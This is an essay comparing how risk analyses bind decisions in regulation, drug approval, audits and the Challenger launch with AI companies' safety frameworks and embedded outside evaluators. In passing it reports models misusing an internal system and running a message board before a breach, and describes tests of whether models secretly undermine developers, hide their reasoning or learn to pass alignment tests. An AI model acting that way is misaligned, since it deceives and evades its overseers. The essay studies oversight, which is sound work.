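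Hahn and Tetlock (2008), in *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?*, found little evidence that economic analysis had a large overall effect on regulatory decisions. They couldn't calculate how often an analysis changed a decision, but they could count how often the government went ahead despite an unfavorable one. Of 95 major rules from 1995 to 2005 with usable estimates, 14 probably had costs greater than their benefits, by a total of about $2.8 billion a year.

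Some benefits are hard to put a price on, and Congress sometimes leaves an agency little choice, so those 14 rules aren't all cases of officials ignoring an analysis. The other 81 don't show that the analysis worked, because agencies might have written them the same way without it.

A study of 69 proposed rules from 1967 to 1991 comes closer to a proper test, because it compared the rules that the government rejected with those it adopted. The rejected rules would have cost only slightly more for each life saved. The difference should have been large if officials were using the analysis to reject wasteful rules. The final versions of the rules were also no more cost-effective than the proposals.

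The Reagan administration came into office in 1981 intending to scrap limits on lead in gasoline. Analysts then found that lead did far more damage to health than officials had believed, including by raising adults' blood pressure. They estimated that a stricter limit would cost less than $2 billion over four years and bring net benefits of $4 billion to $20 billion. The administration tightened the limits instead. This is unusually good evidence that analysis influenced a decision, because officials had announced the opposite intention beforehand.

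Cases like this one can justify formal analysis even though it usually changes little. Hahn and Tetlock estimate that analysing and reviewing all major rules costs roughly $72 million a year, so a single improvement worth $1 billion would cover the cost for almost 14 years.

They give several reasons why officials set analyses aside. An agency may not want an analysis that conflicts with its agenda. Politicians often care more about who gains and who loses than about the total net benefit. Much of the work is also poor. In a sample of 74 environmental analyses, 69 percent gave no figure for net benefits. A minister or chief executive may be right to ignore a bad analysis.

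### Expert votes and audit recommendations

The FDA can ask a committee of outside experts to vote on whether it should approve a drug, but the vote isn't binding. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) compared 298 votes from 2010 to 2021 with what the FDA had done by November 2022. The agency's actions matched 262 of the votes, or 88 percent.

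The FDA followed the committee's advice less often when the committee voted against a new drug. It approved 97 percent of new drugs after a favourable vote, but also a third of those that received an unfavourable one. The median wait for approval after an unfavourable vote was almost two years, so many of these approvals may have relied on new evidence from the companies. But the FDA rarely asked the committee to look again. For two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, the experts voted to wait for trial results, but the FDA approved both before the results were in.

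Other counts are similar. BioWorld reported 78 percent agreement across 376 votes from 2008 to 2015, and *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* found 85 percent across 88 meetings.

Some agreement would happen by chance. In Daval and colleagues' data on new drugs, committees favoured 71 percent of the drugs and the FDA approved 78 percent. If the FDA had ignored both the votes and the evidence behind them, the two would still have agreed about 62 percent of the time. The actual rate was 88 percent, so chance doesn't explain all of the agreement. The committees may have persuaded the FDA, or the experts and the FDA's own reviewers may have read the same trial results and reached the same view. Daval and colleagues mention a third possibility, that the FDA arranges meetings in a way that favours the decision it already wants.

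An agency can also avoid disagreement with its advisers by not asking for their advice. The FDA held 50 of these advisory meetings on drugs in 2012 and 18 in 2021. STAT's *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* (2026) counts 14 meetings across the whole agency in 2025, down from 38 the year before. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* quotes George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, as saying of panels that vote on individual drugs, "I don't think they're needed". He also complained about how much work they made for companies and the agency.

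The FDA went against three of its advisory committees' seven votes in 2025, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. It had gone against 16 percent in the previous five years. At that rate, three or more disagreements in seven would happen by chance about 9 percent of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the agency has become less willing to follow their advice. The drop in meetings is much clearer.

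The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tracks whether its recommendations are carried out. GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* reports that agencies or Congress had carried out 77 percent of recommendations within five years. The 2024 figure was 70 percent, but GAO had allowed only four years then, so the extra year may account for the entire increase. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* reports that 72 percent of 2,148 recommendations about duplication and savings had been fully addressed by March 2026.

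Most of these recommendations are modest. In 2016, for example, GAO found that student loan borrowers on the West Coast had trouble reaching their call centres, and it recommended minimum opening hours. The Department of Education set them in October 2024, so the recommendation would count as a failure if assessed after five years but a success after nine. Auditors can also raise their success rate by recommending things they expect agencies to accept, though nothing suggests that GAO does this deliberately.

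### Why nobody should rank these rates

| Field | Measure | Rate | Who judged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British planning | Decisions that would have been reversed without an assessment | 3% of 40 | Planning officers |
| American regulation | Major rules that probably cost more than they were worth | 15% of 95 | Hahn and Tetlock, using agencies' estimates |
| American medicines | FDA actions that matched the experts' vote | 88% of 298 | Daval and colleagues, using public records |
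| Federal audits | Recommendations carried out within five years | 77% | GAO |

Only the planning figure is an estimate of what would have happened without the analysis, and it rests on officials' opinions about their own decisions. The FDA and GAO rates measure agreement. Wood and Jones would probably have got a much higher number if they had measured agreement instead, by checking how often councils followed what their officers recommended after reading the assessment.

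The stakes and the decision-makers' incentives also differ. An agency can extend a call centre's hours without giving up anything it cares about, while a drug company may lose years of work if the FDA rejects its drug. An AI company judges its own product, whereas the FDA doesn't profit from the drugs it approves.

A further problem with the AI record is that companies produce both the findings and the responses. Six of the 13 notable threshold findings came with new safeguards, but that proportion means little because the list leaves out routine cases and a company that expects an awkward finding can change the threshold first. The closest equivalent of the FDA figure would be how often OpenAI's leaders follow their Safety Advisory Group, but OpenAI doesn't publish that.

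### Analysis as a sign of good management

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) offers an explanation that sociologists still use for why organisations keep paying for analysis even if it often leaves the decision unchanged. It argues that many organisations adopt departments, rules and procedures because everyone expects a proper organisation to have them, whereas the usual view was that organisations create them to coordinate their work. A company without a personnel department or a safety policy looks negligent, however well it treats its staff.

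They call these expectations "myths", meaning that people take them for granted and seldom check whether they work in a particular case, not that they are false. An organisation that meets them gains trust, money and a better chance of survival, "independent of the immediate efficacy" of what it has adopted.

Following every official procedure can take time away from the work, but an organisation that drops the procedures loses respect. Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations respond by keeping the official procedures while letting their actual work diverge from them. These organisations avoid inspecting their work closely, because an inspection would reveal the gap, and rely instead on confidence and good faith.

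For AI companies, the theory predicts that safety frameworks will spread quickly once outsiders expect them, look alike even at companies with very different products, and stay vague where precise wording would interfere with a release. Much of this has happened. The theory also predicts that the frameworks will have little effect on engineers' daily work, but Anthropic's classifiers against weapons advice show that this is wrong for at least one threat.

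It would be stronger evidence against the theory if a company gave up something large because of its framework when nobody outside was watching. Such cases are hard to find because outsiders don't see them. Internal records would help, particularly if they showed a team cancelling work after a threshold finding that the company never announced.

In *Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol* (1981), Martha Feldman and James March observed that organisations collect a great deal of information that they don't use. People request reports and decide before reading them. They complain that they don't know enough while ignoring what they have, and gather evidence for a decision after making it.

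Some of this is self-protection, since a manager is more likely to get into trouble for knowing too little than for ordering an unnecessary report. But Feldman and March also thought that gathering information works as a signal. In a culture that admires rational choice, a person who asks for analysis looks competent, and outsiders who can't judge the decision can at least see that somebody studied it first.

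Similarly, in one study that Cashmore and colleagues describe, British planning officers asked developers for more information in about 70 percent of cases, seemingly whether or not they thought the original assessment was adequate. The requests may still have been useful, because an adequate report can leave an important question open.

The signalling account implies that AI companies will keep adding tests even after the tests stop affecting decisions, because the tests can still impress readers. If that is right, system cards will get longer while fewer of the results in them could change a release.

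The best evidence that risk analyses aren't only for show would be companies committing beforehand to act on a particular score, or dropping tests that no longer inform them. OpenAI had made such a commitment, and it added extra cyber safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex after the model passed tests that its predecessor had failed. Anthropic did something like dropping a test when it ended routine reviews of training data that had found nothing new. Both companies could still be running other tests mainly for the people who read their reports.

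### When people follow the policy and the policy doesn't work

Researchers who built on Meyer and Rowan use the term "decoupling" for the separation between formal policy and practice. Bromley and Powell (2012) argued in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* that an organisation can also do exactly what its policy requires and still not achieve the policy's purpose.

A company whose framework requires tests for dangerous biology might break its own policy by skipping them. Or it might run every test carefully, but with written questions that don't measure whether anyone could succeed in a laboratory. It would then be following its policy, but the public would be no better protected than if it had skipped the tests. The second failure is harder to notice because an auditor who compares the company's actions with its rules will find nothing wrong.

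Bromley and Powell expected the second kind to become more important. Outsiders increasingly demand transparency and accountability, so an organisation that ignores its own policy takes a risk. Organisations therefore carry out their policies, but outsiders often find it much harder to check whether the activity does any good.

Some scholars doubt that the word "decoupling" should cover both problems. Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, question whether the wider idea still belongs to institutional theory. The distinction is useful in practice either way. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024), a study of corporate social responsibility, similarly argues that research should move on from whether companies carry out such activities to what the activities achieve for society and the environment.

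AI is an unusually good test of this account, because California began enforcing companies' own frameworks in 2026 and outside auditors are due to start work soon. If Bromley and Powell are right, open violations should become rarer and compliance teams should grow, without a matching fall in danger. Frequent violations despite the auditors would be evidence against the first part of this prediction. The second part would be wrong if better compliance led to, for example, fewer successful jailbreaks or fewer escapes from test environments per million hours that models run.

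Those measures are only partial, since nobody can wait for enough catastrophes to see whether they have become rarer. The measures also won't rise and fall together at every company. Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, found that American nonprofits facing common pressures responded in different ways, so paperwork might be a formality at one company and serve its purpose at another.

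### Plans for disasters that nobody has managed before

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for extreme events. Oil companies had plans for cleaning up enormous spills at sea, a utility had a plan for evacuating people around its nuclear power station on Long Island, and the American government had plans for protecting the population in a nuclear war. Nobody had ever done these things successfully, so the planners had almost no experience to work from.

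Clarke called such plans "fantasy documents", though he didn't think the planners were necessarily lying. They often made an unfamiliar disaster seem manageable by comparing it with a familiar one, such as by treating a giant spill as a larger version of the small ones crews had already cleaned up. The comparison reassures regulators, the public and often the planners themselves. It can also do harm, since people accept a danger they might have refused if they had known no workable plan existed.

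On this account, AI companies' plans should be boldest for systems that nobody has built. Two early promises fit this well. In 2023, OpenAI promised to work out within four years how to control AI far smarter than people, and Anthropic promised early on to secure its models against the most capable hackers before going further. More recent documents fit less well. Anthropic now admits that it can't promise that level of security by itself, and OpenAI left its standard for Critical models blank, which is worrying in its own way but doesn't reassure anyone as a bold plan might.

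Clarke's argument would be much weaker for a company that rehearsed its emergency plans under realistic conditions and published what went wrong. It would also be weaker if the company reduced its activities when a rehearsal failed. A plan that has survived several serious attempts to break it isn't a fantasy, even if the full disaster has never happened.

### Protecting the organisation

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, described a different motive in *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004). An organisation that handles a danger to the public also risks being blamed if something goes wrong. Power argued that organisations increasingly manage the risk of blame at the expense of managing the danger to the public. Staff follow procedures they can defend afterwards and add disclaimers to what they write. They become reluctant to use their own judgement, which might be better than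 the procedure but would be harder to justify at an inquiry.

In Meyer and Rowan's theory, organisations seek approval, and almost any respectable procedure is enough to win it. Power argues instead that they fear blame, so they concentrate on the harms that someone could trace back to them.

This suggests that AI companies will put more effort into stopping a model from answering a question about anthrax, which would look terrible in the news, than into slower dangers with no obvious culprit. It also suggests that they will block too much, since refusing a biologist would embarrass them less than helping a terrorist. Anthropic's decision to launch Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked is consistent with this, but it is equally consistent with honest caution.

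Two months later, Anthropic stopped blocking most of those questions, which is more informative because it exposed the company to more blame if it had made a mistake. Fear of blame can't explain that change, though commercial pressure may. Power's account also doesn't easily explain voluntary admissions, such as Anthropic's publication of lapses that outsiders would probably never have discovered. The account would fit the evidence better if companies stopped making such admissions now that prosecutors and shareholders can use them in court.

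### The night before the Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint, but the cold had made them too stiff to do so fast enough.

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had seen this danger the evening before. The forecast was for a night well below freezing. In a conference call with NASA, they recommended not launching unless the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer. That was the O-ring temperature at the coldest earlier launch, when a lot of gas had got past the first ring in a joint.

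NASA's booster managers objected. One said he was appalled by the recommendation, and another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's staff left the call to talk among themselves. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager then told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without the engineers, returned to the call and recommended a launch. The NASA officials with the final say never learned of the dispute.

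Boisjoly later told the presidential commission on the accident that the meeting had reversed the usual burden of proof. Thiokol normally had to show that its boosters were ready to fly, but that night its engineers had to show that they weren't. They couldn't, because no shuttle had launched in such cold and the evidence from earlier flights looked mixed, since gas had leaked past an O-ring at 75°F as well as on colder flights. Under the usual burden of proof, the same evidence would have been a reason to wait.

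The evidence was better than it looked in the meeting, where the discussion centred on flights with damage. The commission added the flights without any:

| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage or leaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven troubled ones was only about 1 in 300. The commission chose where to divide the flights after the accident, so this calculation somewhat overstates the evidence. Even so, a simple table of flights the company already knew about would have helped the engineers considerably.

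AI companies have sometimes required proof that a model is safe and sometimes proof that it is dangerous. Anthropic kept stronger safeguards on Opus 4 because it couldn't show that the model was safe without them. OpenAI left out a safeguard on GPT-5.3-Codex because it had no proof that the model could work alone for long periods. If the burden of proof matters as much as Boisjoly thought, companies should use safeguards when the evidence is doubtful far more often if they require proof of safety than if they require proof of danger. If they behave the same under both rules, that would suggest that something else, such as the cost of the safeguard, determines what they do.

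### How damage came to seem normal

After years in the archives, the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that the people involved in the Challenger disaster had mostly followed NASA's rules. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she rejected the common explanation that managers knew the risk and gambled to keep to the schedule, though she had started with a similar view.

On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, gas damaged an O-ring that was supposed to stay untouched. Engineers studied the damage, ran tests and concluded that the ring could survive worse. They also believed that the second ring would hold if the first one failed, so they recorded the damage as an acceptable risk. When more damage appeared on later flights, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Each safe return seemed to confirm their judgment, and they came to accept slightly more damage each time.

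Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". No single step looked reckless to the people taking it. By January 1986, Thiokol's engineers were arguing that a problem they had repeatedly accepted was now too dangerous, and NASA's managers noticed the inconsistency. The managers also expected numbers, and an engineer's feeling that cold rubber was dangerous carried little weight in that culture, just as OpenAI gave little weight to testers who thought an update to GPT-4o felt slightly off.

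Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied industrial accidents, objected that Vaughan had used culture to explain an exercise of power. The engineers closest to the O-rings didn't think the launch was normal and said so, but people with more authority and a schedule to keep overruled them. Perrow's account is better for the final evening, when Thiokol's managers left the engineers out of the decision, but Vaughan explains much better why NASA was still flying with damaged O-rings more than four years after it first saw them, including on many flights that caused no heated dispute.

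If Vaughan is right, an AI company's records should show the same odd behaviour recurring, with staff describing it more mildly each time and sincerely believing that they are within the rules. Perrow's objection instead predicts clear warnings from staff and replies about deadlines from managers. OpenAI's record before the Hugging Face breach contains something of both. Responders let a test continue after finding that models were misusing an internal system, and executives replied to two worried employees that tests had to move quickly.

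Anthropic's system cards are a less obvious case. The company concluded that Mythos Preview was below its AI research threshold, but with less confidence than it had for any earlier model. Vaughan's process begins this way, with the same conclusion resting on weaker evidence. But people who have come to see a problem as normal usually stop mentioning it, and Anthropic pointed out that its confidence had fallen. Vaughan's account would seem not to fit Anthropic if the company refused to clear a later model on evidence at least as strong as it had accepted before.

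The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission, asked people at NASA how likely a shuttle flight was to end in the loss of the vehicle and crew. Working engineers said around 1 in 100, while management said 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that, at management's rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, the second in 2003, when Columbia was destroyed. If the risk of loss were 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of two or more losses in that many flights would be about 39 percent. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, it would be roughly one in a million. Foam had been hitting the shuttles for years before a piece of it fatally damaged Columbia, and NASA had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem.

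NASA's managers had an incentive to believe the lower estimate of risk, since they had to defend the programme to Congress and the public. AI executives have to defend their programmes to investors, so Feynman's finding suggests that they will give lower estimates of danger than the people who work on the models. Late in 2026 many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly thought their companies' best unreleased models were too dangerous to release, but this came from anonymous sources, who aren't a fair sample of the staff. A company could easily test the prediction by privately asking its researchers and its executives for the same probabilities and publishing both sets of answers. If the two sets matched, the comparison with NASA would be wrong on this point.

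## What makes a risk analysis more likely to bind?

A risk analysis binds a company most firmly when the company can't go ahead until someone outside it accepts the analysis. No leading AI company has given an outside assessor that power. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside researchers work in their offices, examine their models and publish findings, but the published terms don't give these researchers the power to stop a release. A company can also bind itself, for example by deciding in advance what it will do when the evidence is unclear.

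### Assessors inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers often got a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do damage while only staff use it, and because much of the risk depends on how the company monitors its models. Tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which happened much earlier in development.

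Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving METR, a nonprofit evaluator, "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions. Six METR staff have Anthropic laptops and desks, and roughly the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk team. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic doesn't pay METR, and METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees.

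Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study in which Anthropic had much wider rights. According to METR, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers move faster. That is a real danger if the details are about how to speed up AI research, but a company would also say this to protect its trade secrets.

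METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI had probably caused most of the increase. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes AI plausibly doubling the pace of progress. If AI caused 70 percent of the increase, it would have raised the pace on its own to about 1.7 times the earlier rate, which is close to a doubling. In its companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

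A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. White (2026), who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full report or the missing information. He accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." The committee could at least ask about the redactions because METR had disclosed that they existed and how much they mattered.

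There is little evidence that METR has changed a model release. Anthropic released new models in the same month as the two papers, but METR had judged the risk from the earlier models to be low, so it had given no reason to hold back. Anthropic's training delay, announced at the end of November, fits METR's finding, but Amodei had already called for slower progress in September. METR's clearest effect so far is on a document, Anthropic's February Risk Report. In May, after criticising the report's evidence, METR (2026) wrote that it expected the company to revise the public text. By then Opus 4.6, the main model in question, had been on sale for three months.

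*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can take back any authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR's reviews of Anthropic have been fairly blunt, so the social ties may matter less than they seem to. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but banks don't have the power to remove those examiners.

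### OpenAI's four pilots

Sam Altman promised similar access in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, all narrower than METR's arrangement at Anthropic. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts them with Altman's promise of "employee level" access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to that.

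| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Known limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months. OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Only that run in the first phase |
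| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks. OpenAI approves the staff and can request redactions. Nothing published about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the deal. The right is useful because readers can tell a clean result from one with evidence missing, though they still don't get to see that evidence.

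Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most damaging restriction, because it covers the models that outsiders know least about. But Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, the board committee that can review OpenAI's releases, and can also raise concerns with it directly.

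That route could have mattered before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's staff had found the models' message board by 27 June, but the leaders who restarted the tests on 7 July didn't know about it. An assessor who had also seen it and could report to OpenAI's board would have had ten days to tell someone senior, though it's unclear whether the board would have acted.

### Who can refuse, and what happens when nobody knows

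*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that most companies don't make clear who makes the final decision or who can veto it. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. A company may have better procedures than it publishes, but an employee who wants to object to a decision needs to know who can veto it.

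A risk analysis is more likely to bind when a release needs approval, because the release then waits if nobody acts. OpenAI's board can reverse a release but doesn't have to approve it first, so the release goes ahead if the board does nothing. Anthropic's board and trust must approve a Risk Report only when the decision to go ahead rests partly on how much risk the company adds to what rivals' models already pose.

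A company also needs a default rule for what to do when its test results are inconclusive. If tests gave a clear answer for three models in ten, the company would apply the default to the other seven.

Reasonable evidence suggests that defaults change decisions. AI companies added most of their new safeguards because they couldn't rule out a danger, whereas OpenAI omitted one for GPT-5.3-Codex because it assumed the model couldn't work alone for long. But these decisions may have differed for other reasons, such as the cost of each safeguard.

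Medicines are a stronger case because a drug company loses sales while it waits for a decision. It can't sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, so even the drugs that the FDA approved against its advisers' votes stayed off the market for a long time first. An AI company that disagrees with its own advisers doesn't have to wait.

A default creates pressure to call unclear evidence clear, which was Karnofsky's complaint about Anthropic's old policy. Giving the judgement to someone who loses nothing if the answer is "we don't know" would reduce that pressure.

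### Making the developer prove that a system is safe

To make a safety case, a developer starts from the claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, so that a reader can see which part fails if the evidence turns out to be wrong. Stelling and colleagues list three arguments that AI developers typically use:

- the model isn't able to cause the harm
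- the safeguards would stop it even if it could
- the model is unlikely to try.

The easiest safety argument to test is that a model lacks dangerous abilities. Companies are losing the ability to make this argument as their models pass tests that earlier models failed.

Since the 1990s, an offshore oil operator in Britain has had to submit a safety case and have the regulator accept it before running a platform. A public inquiry under the judge Lord Cullen recommended this system after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988. The burden of proof is on the operator, so a regulator who isn't persuaded doesn't have to prove that the platform is dangerous. Thiokol's engineers were in the opposite position the night before the Challenger launch, when they were expected to prove that launching was unsafe.

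A safety case can also be worthless. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had been finished the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the review of the accident, found that the safety case had missed serious dangers, largely because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe and wrote the case to support that conclusion.

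AI companies face that temptation too, and they can release a model without a regulator accepting their safety case. OpenAI published early guidelines for safety cases in September, and Google DeepMind requires an internal body to approve one before broad deployment. Anthropic's old policy required that, once a model could replace an entry-level researcher, the company make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risks. But GovAI points out that Anthropic now only recommends that the industry make a comparable argument.

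Apollo's work at OpenAI should help with one kind of safety case. It will test four claims: that training didn't reward models for undermining their developers, that hard tests don't provoke them to do so, that they haven't tried it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. OpenAI has a fairly good argument if all four hold, but the second and third become much weaker if the last one fails, because a model could have hidden what it was doing.

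Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Engineers on an oil platform know how gas burns, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment test may show only that training taught the model to do well on such tests.

This makes it hard to put the burden of proof on AI companies. A regulator might be so strict that it accepts no safety case for a very capable model, which would amount to a ban, or so lenient that it accepts arguments that can't support their conclusion. Cotra's objection is right about the science, but it isn't a reason to let companies go ahead. If nobody can make a convincing case that a model is safe, that is worth knowing before release, and a developer who has to write the case down will find it harder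 to overlook. Cotra wants companies to publish the evidence so that researchers can work out better standards, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's redactions.

### Staff who object

Employees usually see a problem before outsiders do, so what happens to them when they object affects whether a risk analysis binds. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

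OpenAI says the dismissals followed an investigation into how the three had handled sensitive information, and "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a real confidentiality rule while trying to warn an evaluator, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. OpenAI could help settle the matter by letting someone independent review the investigation and report whether the company had treated other breaches the same way.

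The case also affects the new assessors, since they depend on employees to tell them where to look. Anthropic says it encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. OpenAI signed its agreement with METR five weeks after the dismissals, and an employee there might reasonably hesitate to say anything that isn't on an approved list. OpenAI would give up little by adopting a written rule that staff can't be punished for answering an assessor's questions.

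California's SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to investigate. That list doesn't include outside evaluators such as METR, so the law may not protect staff who take their concerns to one.

Protecting safety staff who raise objections helps them keep speaking up, but it doesn't ensure that decision-makers listen. Before the Challenger launch, engineers' objections never reached the NASA officials who made the final decision. A company could require that any written objection from its safety staff go to whoever approves the release, and that this person answer it in writing. There is no good public evidence yet on whether this changes release decisions, but it would at least prevent the person who approved the release from claiming not to have known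 about the objection.

### Building the safeguards early

How easily a company can follow a rule depends a lot on what it has already built. Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 seven months before it needed them. If it had started preparing only when it could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections, it would have had to choose between a long delay and breaking its policy.

For the invented company with the uncertain test, a flagged model had a 0.34 chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model would do 20 units of harm, so the expected harm from a flagged model was about 6.8. A long pause cost 8, so the company wouldn't pause. Suppose that work done in advance shortens the pause and cuts its cost to 5, while the danger and the test stay the same. The company now pauses whenever the test flags a model. After allowing for unnecessary pauses, it gains about 1.5 units per model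 on average, so the early work is worth paying for if it costs less than that.

Real cases also support this, though other explanations are possible. OpenAI already had safeguards for models rated High in biology when it needed similar ones for cyber, and it released GPT-5.3-Codex without a known delay. However, OpenAI hadn't specified a standard for Critical models, and Astra led to weeks of disrupted work.

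Stelling and colleagues found that companies tend to promise to develop safeguards rather than specify them in advance. The researchers want more detail earlier, because a dangerous ability could appear suddenly. GovAI notes that Anthropic's old policy was meant to set out safeguards for two levels beyond its current models, while the new one covers only the next level. Anthropic's reason was that detailed plans for distant models were too rigid. That is a fair reason not to choose methods early, but a weaker reason not to reserve staff and money, which a company can redirect when it learns more.

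Early work helps only with dangers the company has thought of and knows how to reduce. Anthropic, for example, had no cyber threshold to prepare for before Mythos Preview. No company yet has a safeguard it could finish in advance against a model that deceives its developers. A company can still set aside time for unexpected safety problems. If a training schedule already includes two months for them, a team that finds one in the first week doesn't have to ask an executive to delay the launch.
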